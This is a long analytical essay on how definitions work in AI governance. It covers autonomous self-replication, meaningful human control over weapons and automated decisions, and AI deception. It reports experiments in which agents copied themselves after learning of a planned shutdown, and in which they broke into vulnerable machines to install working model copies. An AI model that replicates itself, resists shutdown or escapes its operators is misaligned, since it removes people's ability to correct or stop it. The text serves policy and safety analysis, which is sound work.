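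In another trial, Pan and colleagues told a system to keep itself running through an upgrade but did not ask it to copy itself. After reading a file that said the old version would be shut down permanently, the system copied itself to another device. This is closer to what people fear, although making a copy was arguably a way of following the instruction.

### Six systems against three definitions

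The following systems test the definitions. The first is a backup script that copies a disk, including itself, to another machine every night. The second is an ordinary computer worm, which spreads from machine to machine without any AI. The third is the same worm with a language model inside that plays no part in the spreading. The fourth is an agent that makes a copy of itself on the same machine, as in the Fudan experiments.

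The fifth is an agent that installs a different model on other machines and leaves it to continue the task. The sixth copies its instructions, memory and software to new machines but never moves any weights, because each copy pays a company for access to the model. If both can also earn money, adapt and hide, the only possible reason to exclude them is that they don't copy their own weights.

| System | Fudan's literal definition | METR's definition | RepliBench's four capabilities | Should it count? |
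|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup script | No, the copy isn't running | No | No | No |
| Ordinary worm | No, but only because it isn't AI | No | No | No |
| Worm carrying a model | Yes | No | Arguably | No |
| Agent copying itself locally | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent building a different successor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent spreading through rented access | No | No | No | Usually |

The results in the first two rows are correct, but the literal definition excludes the worm only by requiring an "AI system". Lawyers have had great trouble defining "AI", so this requirement is a weak basis for excluding it.

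The worm carrying a model is a counterexample to the literal definition. It may be hard to stamp out, but so is the same worm without the model, and laws and security software already deal with worms. It is unclear whether the worm counts as autonomous replication under RepliBench. Judged by results, it obtains hardware, copies the weights there and persists, but it could not attempt most of RepliBench's tasks, such as opening an account with a cloud provider.

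Counting the local copy as autonomous replication also makes the definition too broad if the term is meant to trigger emergency measures. The copy is useful evidence as an early warning, which is mostly how the Fudan group presents it.

The last two rows are more serious because all three definitions exclude systems that could escape. The definitions require a copy of the system itself, but it doesn't matter to people trying to shut down a harmful operation whether the next machine runs the same weights.

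Agents have already set up a different model as their successor in an experiment. Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, tested whether agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working AI system there. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run only on their developers' servers and couldn't bring their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Leaving out refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The best open model, which did copy itself, also reached 33%. Under the literal definition, none of Claude Opus 4.6's runs counts as replication, because the model it installed was not a copy of itself.

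RepliBench's tasks handle this case better than its list of capabilities does. Several of them involve moving or running "a set of" weights, which need not be the agent's own. An agent that could install only other models would not meet the definition but could still pass those tests.

An agent that rents access to its model is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues exclude this case because the model's provider can cut off the original and every copy. That reasoning holds if there is only one provider and it can identify the agent's accounts. If many companies host the same open model, the agent can move to another when one cuts it off, so no single provider can shut down every copy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested whether their models could write a worm that relies on a remote model, so they evidently thought the case relevant.

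Read strictly, METR's definition would also exclude an agent that ran entirely on stolen hardware and couldn't make money, because making money is one of the four abilities the definition requires. Such an agent wouldn't need money, since it would get its computing power by breaking into machines. METR's phrase "to the extent that" softens this, since an agent can have the capability to a degree, but a rule that triggers duties needs a yes-or-no test.

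### What each repair costs

To exclude the local copy, a drafter could require a copy on hardware that the system's operator doesn't control. The warning would then come later, and the evidence would be harder to gather, because a realistic test means letting a system copy itself beyond its operator's control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that responsible research may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. The narrower definition would also miss an agent that hid copies of itself throughout its developer's data centers, because the developer controls that hardware, at least on paper.

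The definition could exclude the worm carrying a model by adding a test based on the engineers' check for vacuity, which is whether the package still spreads with the model removed. If it does, the model wasn't responsible for the spread. The Fudan systems pass this test because nothing would have happened without the model. However, the definition would no longer cover a simple worm that delivers a dangerous model to thousands of machines. A developer could also exploit the change by writing the copying procedure into the scaffolding and then saying that the model had not replicated anything.

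A definition that covers a system installing a different model as its successor can't require a "copy of itself". One international statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists after a meeting in Beijing, extends its red line to new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Without an exception for approved work, this would also cover an agent that a laboratory uses, openly and under supervision, to help build its next model. It could still miss the Palisade case, because the Qwen model that Claude Opus 4.6 installed managed the same break-in and set-up in only 19% of its own runs and so was hardly of similar ability at this task.

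A definition that covers agents running on rented access to a model can't require them to copy the weights. Without that requirement, it also covers a lot of ordinary software, since programs routinely start extra agents through paid access to a model when there is more work to do. A definition that does require copying the weights can also be too broad. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts as self-replication any case where an agent deploys a full working replica on other machines "without human supervision". In one of its tests, an agent has to balance the load on a language-model service. Cloud software has long done this by starting more copies when traffic rises, and an agent that does so within its limits has done what its owner wanted. The report's concern is agents that ignore quotas or instructions not to spread.

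A definition could separate the two by permission, but it would have to say whose permission counts. A criminal who releases a self-spreading agent has given it permission, and Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by people as one of their two threat models, alongside agents that spread on their own initiative. It would be better to require permission from the owner of the machine that receives the copy than from the person who launched the agent. That test would exclude the load balancer and include the criminal's agent, but it would miss an agent that honestly rents all its hardware and that nobody can find afterwards.

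A scale avoids some of these choices, because nobody has to decide whether a borderline case "really" replicates. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication from level 0, plain file copying, to level 5, advanced management of many copies, and has a second scale for persistence. But the replication scale can rank cases oddly. The nightly backup script reaches level 3 because it sends its copy to another machine, while a Fudan agent that sets up a working copy in a neighboring container reaches only level 2. Lawmakers would also have to choose the level at which a law's duties begin.

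Combining the results into one number creates further counterexamples. SOCK's overall score rewards speed, stealth and low resource use as well as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last of eight models, with a score of 7.58, because it was slow and went over budget on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place with 52.76. A system that replicated reliably but slowly would not trigger a rule based on that score.

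### Red lines and company frameworks

International statements emphasize permission. The ministers who met at the 2024 Seoul AI summit described the danger as replication and adaptation "conducted without explicit human approval or permission". In the main Fudan experiments, the researchers told the system to replicate, so it had approval. A strict reader could say that those trials fall outside the Seoul wording, though they do show an ability that the system could use without approval.

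The Beijing statement requires people to both explicitly approve and assist before an AI system can copy or improve itself. Requiring assistance makes it much stricter than the Seoul wording, because a system that can copy itself unaided violates it even if its owner approves every copy. The load balancer would violate this wording, and the Fudan group has a good case under it that its systems had crossed a red line. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed banning attempts at self-replication, successful or not, arguing that simple attempts are easy to define and detect. The load balancer is a counterexample to his proposal too.

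METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frameworks that set thresholds at which an ability would pose severe risk and call for new protections. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as Pan and colleagues quote it, placed a model at the critical level if it could do any one of three things: "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, get its own weights out past current security, or do AI research entirely by itself. This threshold is harder to avoid than METR's definition, because a model had to lack all three abilities to stay below it, while a system falls outside METR's definition if it lacks any one ability on the list.

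Other companies did not always require copies. Google DeepMind tested for "self-proliferation" by checking whether an agent could maintain a network of AI agents, acquire resources and improve itself. That would cover both the different successor and the agent on rented access. Anthropic asked whether a model could make progress towards accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". This also covers both, but it is too broad, because a system that would keep going only until somebody turned it off could satisfy the part about survival.

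Two of these companies have since reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first made it a trigger for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked abilities to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Counterexamples to the wording therefore matter less at both companies now, as does finding that a model meets the definition.

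### Whether any system has crossed the line

Uuk and colleagues graded the quality of 19 studies on loss of control, including the March 2025 Fudan study and RepliBench. They gave these two the same marks for validity, but judged autonomous replication "weakly plausible" based on the Fudan study and "weakly implausible" based on RepliBench. Under the review's rules, such a tie yields an overall verdict of "speculative". The labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

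Much of that conflict comes from the definitions. A model that can set up a copy of itself on hardware someone provides, but can't pass a bank's identity check, meets the Fudan definition and fails part of RepliBench. These results concern different abilities, so they aren't evidence for and against the same claim.

The review also stopped collecting studies in August 2025, and the evidence has changed since. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that current systems could not combine the abilities needed for loss of control, over long periods and in real environments. Three months later Air and colleagues reported runs in which a model broke into a machine and installed a complete working copy there. In one run, a single instruction to an open model led to copies on three further machines in succession, in different countries, without human help. Claude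 Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, against 81% for the Opus version released nine months later.

These results answer the complaint about the same machine and partly answer the one about supplied access. The targets were easy, though, each with one planted weakness and no defenses. Nobody was trying to find and remove the copies, and the agents didn't have to earn money. AI systems have met the literal definition since 2024, but the Palisade runs still don't meet METR's.

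## Can a system be under "meaningful human control" when nobody controls it?

A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. Nobody decides to inflate it and nobody could stop it, yet few people would say it is out of control. By contrast, a soldier who presses "approve" for every target a computer proposes takes part in every attack without controlling any of them. A definition of "meaningful human control" has to count the airbag as under human control, but not the soldier's targeting system.

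*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations (UN) talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. States have never agreed on what it means. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude people who press a fire button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote in a 2016 briefing for Article 36 that such a person doesn't exercise control in any substantive sense.

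### Which weapons are autonomous?

Before states can require control over autonomous weapons, they have to define the term. The definition determines which weapons the requirement covers, so governments that own such weapons have an interest in keeping it narrow.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and added that such systems would in effect be self-aware. No weapon met that description, but a weapon can find and kill people without being self-aware. Under this definition, a drone that searches an area for hours and attacks whatever its software classes as a tank would only be "automated". Britain could therefore say, without giving anything up, that it had no intention of developing autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition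 differed from those of other governments, and the ministry replied that it had no plans to change it.

China reached a similar result with a list. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics, which it had first set out in 2018:

- the weapon is lethal
- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task
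- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

On the usual reading, a weapon belongs to the category only if it has all five characteristics, so the drone no longer qualifies once its maker adds a way to call it back, even if nobody ever uses that feature. The fourth characteristic makes the category nearly redundant, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons.

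Definitions can also be too broad. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A land mine arguably fits this definition, because someone arms it and leaves, and it later explodes under whoever steps on it. The directive explicitly exempts mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross instead describes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

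The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a missile defense that then fires by itself. The directive's wording handles that case better than a rule that a person must approve each shot, which would make the defense useless against a fast missile. But "appropriate" is a standard rather than a rule, and the department that builds the weapons also decides what meets it. The wording rules out so little that it is hard to find a counterexample.

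### What the UN talks agreed in 2026

A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its *Rolling text* of December 2025 described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". An earlier draft had dropped the word "identify", and the Chair restored it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* records a concern that this would narrow the definition. The definition probably does exclude simple land mines, because a pressure plate doesn't identify anything, but it would still cover a mine like the US Navy's CAPTOR, which listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them.

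The draft also stated that a system is still covered even if a human sets the parameters of its targets. Otherwise an army could argue that a person who entered "tanks" as the target type had selected each individual tank.

By the final session in August and September 2026, the text had gained a second sentence, which excluded weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets. This was meant to spare ordinary "fire-and-forget" missiles. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Ireland called the sentence a "loophole". The longer and farther a weapon flies, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Suppose an officer picks out a column of trucks at dawn and the missile reaches it at noon, when the trucks are carrying refugees. The system still falls outside the definition,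 because a human chose the target. Brazil proposed wording to take account of time and circumstances. Bangladesh worried instead that "a specific group of targets" might mean a category within which the machine chooses. It preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each one.

Hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair read out an agreed understanding, recorded in another automatic United Nations transcript. Under it, a "specific group" is one that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition still covers a system that chooses within a class of targets. This answers the point Bangladesh raised but doesn't resolve the truck example.

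The Chair also recorded that coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had rejected wording based on what it was designed to do. Ireland had called "designed to" another loophole. Under that wording, a manufacturer could avoid coverage by selling an autonomous weapon as a remotely piloted one with an extra mode. The capability wording is too broad, since it covers an air-defense gun whose crew never switches on the automatic mode. That is tolerable here because most of the draft's provisions regulate the covered weapons rather than ban them.

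Ireland added that trying to agree on a watertight definition before negotiations had begun was "futile". The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) responded to the result with the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and left out "meaningful". Its measures included limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and against how many targets. Another measure was that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall satisfies this measure if it eventually destroys itself. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for an outright ban on systems that inherently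 lack meaningful human control, and objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for it.

Several states read even the softer wording narrowly. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. According to the transcript of a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted states to choose their own forms and methods of control. That would let each government decide whether its own weapons comply. The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

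### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, you are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is your own. A thief who would have left a wallet alone if a police officer had been watching responds to reasons, but someone acting on a compulsion might have taken it anyway.

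Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both parts of the theory to whole systems of people and machines. Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, and ownership became the tracing condition.

Tracking requires the system's behavior to vary with the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. We can check a weapon by imagining that a reason changes and asking whether its behavior would change too, for example whether it would still fire if the person in its sights turned out to be a child.

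Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what its effects might be. A supervisor of a self-driving car who doesn't know the traffic rules wouldn't qualify.

Neither condition requires an operator, a switch or a moment of decision. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while nobody is controlling it, as an airbag is. The airbag responds to the severity of the crash, which is what matters, and its engineers understand it and can answer for it. A land mine fails the tracking condition because it explodes in the same way under a soldier and a child, so the definition excludes mines without a special exception.

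### An operator who doesn't look, and a weapon nobody can stop

The soldier who approves every alert unread still satisfies a rule that "a human must approve each attack." Tracking gives a better test, which is to check what happens when a school bus appears in the picture. The soldier isn't looking, so only the software could hold fire. If it doesn't, the system correctly fails the test.

But suppose the software does recognize the bus and reliably holds fire. Then the system meets the tracking condition, and its engineers satisfy the tracing condition. The soldier contributes nothing, but his name is on every approval, and he will probably be blamed when something goes wrong. The tracing condition requires one person who understands the system, but that person need not be the one who is blamed.

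Something close to this happened in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classed the plane as a missile. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the Patriot crew had waited.

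The second hard case is a weapon that responds to all the right reasons but that nobody can stop after launch. It distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than any human, it stops attacking when someone surrenders, and its designers understand it thoroughly. It appears to meet both conditions. Whether it is a counterexample depends on why people want control. If they want someone to answer for each death, the designers can do that, but if they want to be able to correct unforeseen mistakes, the weapon makes that impossible.

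A defender of the theory can reply that a commander's wish to call off the attack is a relevant reason, so a weapon that ignores it isn't tracking the relevant reasons. This reply works only if the commander's wishes are the reasons that count, and the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that they aren't. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) reports his view that a system must track the reasons people really have, whatever motivates them. A weapon could then disregard a bad order and still count as being under human control. Veluwenkamp himself saw a further difficulty: if some reasons apply to everyone, tracking them doesn't settle whose control the system is under.

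Adding "and someone can stop it" would exclude the weapon. It would also exclude the airbag.

### Four properties and two kinds of reasons

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted something that engineers could use, and proposed four properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a statement of the situations in which it can operate and also of those in which it ought to, and it stays within that domain.
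2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
3. The responsibility a person bears matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property applies to the soldier. If alerts arrive faster than anyone could read them, he lacks the ability to control the system, and it is wrong to make him responsible for it. The same goes for the recruiter in one of the paper's scenarios, where software scores job applicants on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer gets a list of those who passed and no explanation of the scores, so a recruiter could hardly spot a bad rejection.

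Taken alone, though, the third property can be met trivially, a weakness engineers call vacuity. A company can match people's responsibility to their ability by giving them neither. The fourth property rules out the case where nobody is responsible, because it requires someone to be aware of being responsible. A later study by some of the same researchers strengthens the third property to require that humans have "sufficient" ability and authority to control the outcome. That would exclude the unstoppable weapon if "sufficient" includes being able to stop it.

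The other reply concerns which reasons a system tracks. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguished a person's immediate reasons, such as wanting to brake now, from longer-range ones, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond to all of its owner's immediate reasons and still drive in a way the owner would not have chosen.

Baum and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents, using the example of a professor whose agent handles her mail and diary. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students, and the professor cares a great deal about supervising them. The agent would save her no time if she had to approve each reply, but if she only looked at weekly totals, she would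 find out too late.

The proposed solution is to exercise control in advance. The professor writes a document that sets out her purposes, the limits of the agent's authority, what it should consider and when it must ask her. Afterwards she checks what it did and revises the document. Nobody controls the individual replies, but the agent follows reasons she has set.

This answer works well for the airbag and the diary, but the problem with the soldier can recur, since a professor can approve a standard template and never open the logs. Baum and colleagues call that "oversight theatre" and say it doesn't count, because the person must really inspect and revise. They add that people shouldn't yet deploy an agent that can't be overseen in this way. That is the right requirement, but an inspector would still need some way to tell real inspection from oversight theatre.

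### Do people know when they are in control?

An obvious way to tell whether people have meaningful control over a system is to ask them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's answers match what they do. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h, so the drivers only had to steer as they overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the automation failed without warning and the car headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

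Each driver did four trials in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation steered at the same time; the driver could feel the automation's force on the wheel, and the automation could sense the driver's. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. After each trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers compared the ratings with measurements including reaction time, the force on the wheel and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist.

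The measurements did differ between modes. Drivers reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin under shared control. But the researchers found only one of the 15 links they expected between measurements and ratings, which was that drivers felt less "understood" by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other. None of the five measurements expected to correlate with how much control drivers felt did so as predicted. Reaction time showed the opposite of the expected relationship, as drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control.

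Complacency, the natural explanation, doesn't fit well, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which feel more like being in control. The finding may also be due to chance. With 15 tests, a common statistical adjustment lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.003. The result about feeling understood (p = 0.001) meets that threshold, but the one about slow reactions (p = 0.014) doesn't. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

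The automation that gave people the feeling of being understood followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and didn't understand anybody. If a product had to pass a questionnaire about control, its manufacturer could raise the score by tuning the steering wheel.

### How often people defer to machines

The evidence on deference is older and stronger. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. All had gauges they knew were reliable, and some also had a computer that announced events and was occasionally wrong. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although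 the gauges contradicted it.

Professionals also follow wrong advice from software. *Automation Bias* (Goddard et al., 2012), a review of research on software that advises doctors, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of readings were correct, regardless of the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

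*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. This counters some of the stronger claims about automation, but deferring to advice from any source is enough to make a review empty. Experience clearly helps, yet even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

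### "Solely automated" decisions

In data-protection law, a token human has the opposite use. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. A firm can try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk rubber-stamp the automated decisions, and can try the same with the EU AI Act and New York City's law on hiring software.

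European data-protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that a firm can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidelines don't bind courts, and judges can disagree about what a reviewer did. When drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, a court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had made the decisions. In 2023 an appeal court found that human involvement in the same process was little more than symbolic.

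Two companies can also split a decision between them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision. If that were right, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank couldn't explain the score. If a bank employee signed the refusal, Article 22 might not apply to the bank either.

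The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The judges read "decision" broadly and said that a narrow reading would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. Courts are usually reluctant to broaden a term that determines when a rule applies, but here the rule's purpose was clear and a narrow reading would have left the applicant with nobody to ask.

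The "draws strongly" test also has borderline cases. Whether Article 22 covers SCHUFA now depends on how much its customers rely on its score, and the agency responded that most of them consider it important but not usually decisive. A bank can also add a few other factors, or an employee who reads the file and then agrees with the score 99 times out of 100. High agreement doesn't prove that the review is empty, since a careful reviewer would usually agree with an accurate score. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote its version in 2025 so that a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". In principle, that includes decisions a clerk approves without real review, but applying the rule requires lawyers to interpret "meaningful", the word that the diplomats couldn't agree on.

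To test whether screeners are paying attention, airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the scan of an ordinary suitcase, and supervisors check whether the screener notices. A regulator could test a loan officer the same way by slipping in some files where the score is plainly wrong. An officer who approves those too isn't reviewing the files, however long each one stays open on the screen.

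## Which systems break the definitions of "deception"?

Definitions of deception differ on whether the deceiver must intend to deceive. Philosophers usually require intent. On one standard account, to deceive is to intentionally give someone a false belief that you don't hold yourself. Many AI researchers leave intent out because there is no settled way to tell what a language model intends. Consumer law often leaves it out too, since misled customers lose the same money whether or not the seller intended to mislead them.

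"Deception" is usually a triggering term. For example, the EU bans some deceptive AI techniques, and a laboratory may hold back a model if it finds the model deceiving its testers. But a consumer regulator wants to protect buyers, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model would hide its behavior from the people in charge of it. A case can therefore be a counterexample for one purpose but not the other.

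### Reading belief and intention off behavior

Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues gave the most exact version of the intentional definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They worked with structural causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each player can see and how the payoffs depend on the rest. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

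1. S intentionally causes T's decision
2. T believes φ, and φ is false
3. S does not believe φ

Ward and colleagues define an AI system's beliefs by its behavior, because nobody can observe the beliefs directly. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. By this definition, someone who takes an umbrella believes it will rain if they would have left it at home under a clear sky. If they would take it either way, their behavior doesn't reveal any belief about the weather.

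Intention also depends on a comparison between policies, which are plans for what to do in each situation. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, suppose the outcome were guaranteed. If the other policy would then suit the agent just as well, the agent chose the first one to bring the outcome about.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a counterexample to repair an earlier account of intention by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. In the counterexample, an algorithm's goal is to get a user to watch something. It would do best if the user fell asleep, but it can't influence that. Because the earlier account defines intention by the best possible outcome, it implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. The repaired version counts as intended whatever outcomes gave the algorithm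 its reason for choosing the policy.

### A battle, worked through

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. An army, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which, but its enemy, T, doesn't. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

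Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. A weak army that retreats does what suits it but gets attacked, so it scores 1. If it defends instead, T leaves it alone and it scores 2. S therefore defends whether it is strong or weak. T has no reason to change its policy either, because an army that defends is strong nine times out of ten, so T averages 0.9 by leaving it alone and 0.1 by attacking.

When the army is weak and defends anyway, it meets all three conditions:

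- T believes that the army is strong, because T holds back, as it would from an army it had seen to be strong, and would have attacked one it had seen to be weak. The belief is false.
- S intends T to hold back. If T were never going to attack, a weak army would score 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so S would go back to the honest policy.
- S doesn't believe that it is strong, since it has seen that it is weak.

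A system can meet the last condition by having no view on φ, as well as by knowing φ to be false. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behavior doesn't depend on its strength, and under the definition of belief that is enough to mean it doesn't believe it is strong. It is sensible to count systems with no view on φ, because a salesman who says whatever sells, without caring whether it is true, also deceives people.

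In a game this small, a program can check every possible situation. Sahbane and colleagues used such a check during training to block deceptive policies, and S learned the best honest policy. They also tried a cruder method that trained S as if its actions had no effect on T's decision. This worked in the battle, but in a second game S could score only by giving T information, and it learned nothing because the method ruled out honest reports along with dishonest ones.

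### Definitions based on behavior alone

In a widely cited survey, Peter Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, their definition doesn't require the AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. It covers poker programs that bluff and chatbots that flatter.

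*AI Deception* (2025), another survey, also leaves mental states out of its definition but requires that the false belief lead people to act in ways that benefit the AI system. A customer-service chatbot that falsely tells people they have no right to a refund is a counterexample, because the company benefits and it is unclear what would count as a benefit to the chatbot. The survey also refers to outcomes that fit the system's "objectives", which handles the case better if the chatbot's objective is to save the company money.

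A definition that looked only at the finished transcript would do worse. Shkolnikov imagines a degenerate system that flips one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and won't admit it. A transcript-only definition would count those runs as deceitful, though the coins are independent and nothing in the system favors misleading anyone.

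### Two legal tests

Under a test set out in 1983, the US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's decision. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, and half-truths count. Because the duty falls on the company, the test can be applied to a company's chatbot without deciding what the chatbot believes.

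The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in ways that materially distort people's behavior, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or merely the effect. But the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have chosen the technique on purpose, which brings back part of the intention requirement.

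### Six cases

The following cases test both research definitions and both legal tests:

- **Stopped clock.** A shop's clock has stopped, and customers think that they still have time before a sale ends.
- **Bluff.** A poker program raises with a bad hand.
- **True but misleading statement.** A sales bot says that a used car passed its inspection in March, and leaves out that it crashed in April.
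- **Existing false belief.** A customer already thinks, wrongly, that the car was built in Germany, and wouldn't want it otherwise. The bot doesn't know this. It offers him an honest discount, and he buys.
- **Flattering model.** A chatbot praises a poor business plan because its training rewarded answers that users liked.
- **Model with no view.** A developer trains a bot to tell customers that a dangerous heater is safe, but to give inconsistent answers when anyone asks neutrally.

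| Case | Ward's definition | Park's definition | US consumer test | EU ban | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
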